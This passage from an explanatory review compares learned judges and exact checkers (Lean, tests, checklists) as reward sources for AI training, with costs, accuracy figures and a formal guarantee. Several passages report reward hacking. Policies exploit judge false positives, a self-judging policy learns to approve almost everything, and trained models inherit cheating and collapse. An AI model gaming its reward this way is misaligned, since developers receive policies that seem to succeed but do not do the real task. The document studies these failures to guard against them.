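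Milikic and colleagues tried to shorten the wait with a learned judge that predicts Lean's verdict. One model first makes a quick prediction. If it predicts that the proof will pass, a second model generates Lean's likely messages, and the judge accepts the proof only if they contain no error. Lean and the judge start at the same time. When the judge finishes, after about 90 seconds, training uses the verdicts Lean has already returned, about 43% of the total, and the judge's predictions for the rest.

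The table shows the share of 488 competition problems each policy solved after one pass through the training data. Lean checked all the final proofs.

| Source of reward | Seconds per training step | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 | 59.8% | 69.7% |
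| Lean and judge | 720 | 62.2% | 72.4% |

Adding the judge cut the time per step by 31% with almost no loss, and a second run gave similar results. But as the policy changed, the judge's false positive rate rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250, although the rise slowed after step 125. In runs with two simpler judges, the rate reached 74.1% and 99.6%. The better judge might also fail in a longer run, and the Lean verdicts may have kept the policy from exploiting it more.

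### A judge that certifies or declines

Some systems built from learned judges deliberately withhold an answer when they can't confirm it. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested such a system, which works as follows:

1. A model answers the question.
2. A second model, the formalizer, rewrites the answer as a series of steps. It justifies each one with a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question.
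3. Other models judge the steps, and a filter overrules objections that it considers pedantic.
4. If a step fails, the system can try to repair the argument or record an extra assumption, such as a standard choice of units.
5. The system certifies the answer if every step passes, and otherwise declines.

No proof kernel takes part, so certification is still only the opinion of language models.

The team ran the system three times on 100 hard science questions. The first model's initial answers were right 56.3% of the time. The system certified 105 of the 300 attempts (35%), and 92 of those answers (87.6%) were right, so only 31% of all attempts ended with a certified right answer. Certified answers that relied on the extra assumptions were right less often (40 of 51) than those that did not (52 of 54).

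Gains in mathematics depended on how much room there was for improvement. On 30 contest problems, the share of right answers rose from 48.9% to 94.7%, but the system certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On an easier set, the share rose from 96.7% to 98.5%, and the system left 13% of attempts unanswered.

For the science questions, the system used an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per question. Since it certified only 35% of attempts, each certified answer took about 128,000 output tokens. At the average per question, 8,000 responses would require about 931 million input and output tokens. That is 58 times as many as the judge uses in the budget above, although the system's total includes writing the answers.

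Simple voting did nearly as well for the same number of output tokens. An ordinary answer used 5,284 tokens, so the team sampled eight answers per question and accepted the result only if all eight agreed. This rule answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 29 of those right (82.9%). The system's advantage was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so there may have been no real difference. With 30 answers per question, voting reached 92.7% precision on 41% of the questions, but used 57% more tokens in total than the system.

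Unlike voting, the system also produces a step-by-step argument that someone can inspect. Gupta and colleagues had outside models audit the 105 arguments without seeing the correct answers. The auditors accepted between 61% and 68% of them, depending on how the team combined their verdicts. One auditor read all 105 and rejected 25 that had reached the right answer. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the auditors saw shortened arguments and no person checked their verdicts. Still, a developer who wants valid chains should give more weight to the audit results than to the 87.6%.

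Many of the missing verdicts resulted from execution or formalization failures, not faulty reasoning. Of the 300 attempts at the science questions, 112 ended in execution errors, nearly all because a model got stuck. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed questions failed because the formalizer never produced an argument in the required form, so no argument reached a judge. In another comparison, replacing only the formalizer raised the share of certified answers from 14.5% to 30%. The study did not use these verdicts to train a policy.

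### Evidence for inexpensive judges

Plesner and colleagues argue for using much cheaper judges. They trained Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge decided which ones the answer met. The team used 12 judges in training, then had three frontier models score the resulting policies on new questions.

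With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the largest policies scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the frontier models. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cut grading costs by 99.7% but achieved only 82% of the improvement, and 46% on one set of medical questions. A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how good a policy trained with it would be.

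These averages leave out some failures. When an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the judge, a policy of the same size fell from 16 to 8 points on hard medical questions. The team chose Gemma after seeing the results, never trained a policy with one of the frontier models as judge, and did not specifically test for reward hacking.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured success more objectively. The policy had to follow instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a program checked its compliance exactly in the final test. During training, one language model turned each prompt into a checklist and another judged each item separately. The reward was the share of items accepted. The policy's test score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. When the exact program replaced the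 judge in training, the score reached 88.9%.

The smaller judge accepted 87% of single satisfied items, but only 48% of fully correct responses when it judged them as a whole. The judge still had to be independent of the policy. When the policy judged itself without safeguards, its score fell to 55.1%, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the model learning to approve almost everything.

Neither study tested long chains. Their criteria are mostly separate requirements, and an answer can earn partial credit for meeting some of them. Under that scoring, a bundle with a stale approval in the software release would earn six sevenths of the reward, because it passes six of the seven tests.

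Dash and colleagues prove when a checklist gives at least as accurate a training signal as a single verdict. Suppose the judge accepts a share *r* of satisfied items, a share *a* of unsatisfied items, and a share *A* of invalid responses when it judges them whole. For an invalid response that satisfies a share *s* of *K* items, the guarantee holds if errors on different items are independent and

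(*a* + (*r* − *a*)*s*)² + 1/(4*K*) ≤ *A*.

The expression in the outer brackets is the response's expected score, so the guarantee fails when an invalid response is nearly valid. The smaller judge had *r* = 0.873, *a* = 0.283 and *A* = 0.338. If it were equally accurate on the seven release tests, the guarantee would cover a bundle that passes three tests but not a bundle that passes four or more. For the stale approval, the left side is 0.66, almost twice the limit.

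The developer could instead require every item to pass, but then one mistaken rejection is enough to fail a valid bundle. At the same rates, the judge would accept only 39% of valid bundles and about 13% of bundles with one fault.

### Building and maintaining the checker

Tests need maintenance even when they take little compute to run. Dan and colleagues reviewed 731 tasks from a popular coding benchmark and repaired or removed 480. The main problem in 403 of these was a type that makes correct solutions fail, such as a test for behaviour that the instructions never mention. Engineers spent 404 hours, about two per task, on the 200 tasks that the final automated audits had flagged. Before releasing a revised instruction, the team had a second engineer write a solution from its text alone and confirmed that the solution passed the tests.

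Language models can write additional tests very cheaply, but the tests may not work. The first version of Rajan's paper reported repairing 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks, a result that Gupta and Joshi cite with a cost of $3.60. Rajan has since corrected the claim. The nine repairs were improvements in a quality score based partly on a language model's rating of the new tests. When Rajan ran the tests from the $3.60 attempt, they blocked the known wrong patches for only two of the eight tasks that needed repair. A bug had also caused the model to write tests against the wrong set of patches.

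Rajan's later method runs every new test on both the correct and the wrong program before keeping it. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. An audit of 400 examples from another set cost $2.51 and produced working tests for all nine wrong fixes it found. That price covers only model fees, and the method needs a correct program for comparison.

A learned judge also takes work to build. Milikic and colleagues trained theirs on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked. A pool of 64 Lean processes averaging 0.18 seconds per program would take about ten days to check that many. Writing the seven tests for a software release should take much less effort, but the company would also have to record its approvals and builds in exact fields.

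### Repairing the damage from false acceptances

If a developer notices early that a policy is exploiting an error, they can restart training from a saved copy. Otherwise, they may lose the whole run. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, training an eight-billion-parameter policy took about 24 H100-hours, while grading all 96,000 responses in a 100-step run with Gemma would take about 14. A collapsed run would waste more computation than the judge used.

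The damage can also spread to other models, because developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models were trained on solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of them began to cheat within 100 steps, and their performance on the real task collapsed. Filtering the solutions with an accurate checker removed the inherited cheating.

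Human audits can catch such errors earlier, but they take a lot of time. When 1% of accepted outputs are invalid, an auditor needs to check 299 samples. At two hours per sample, roughly what the engineers spent on each flagged coding task, that would take about 600 hours.
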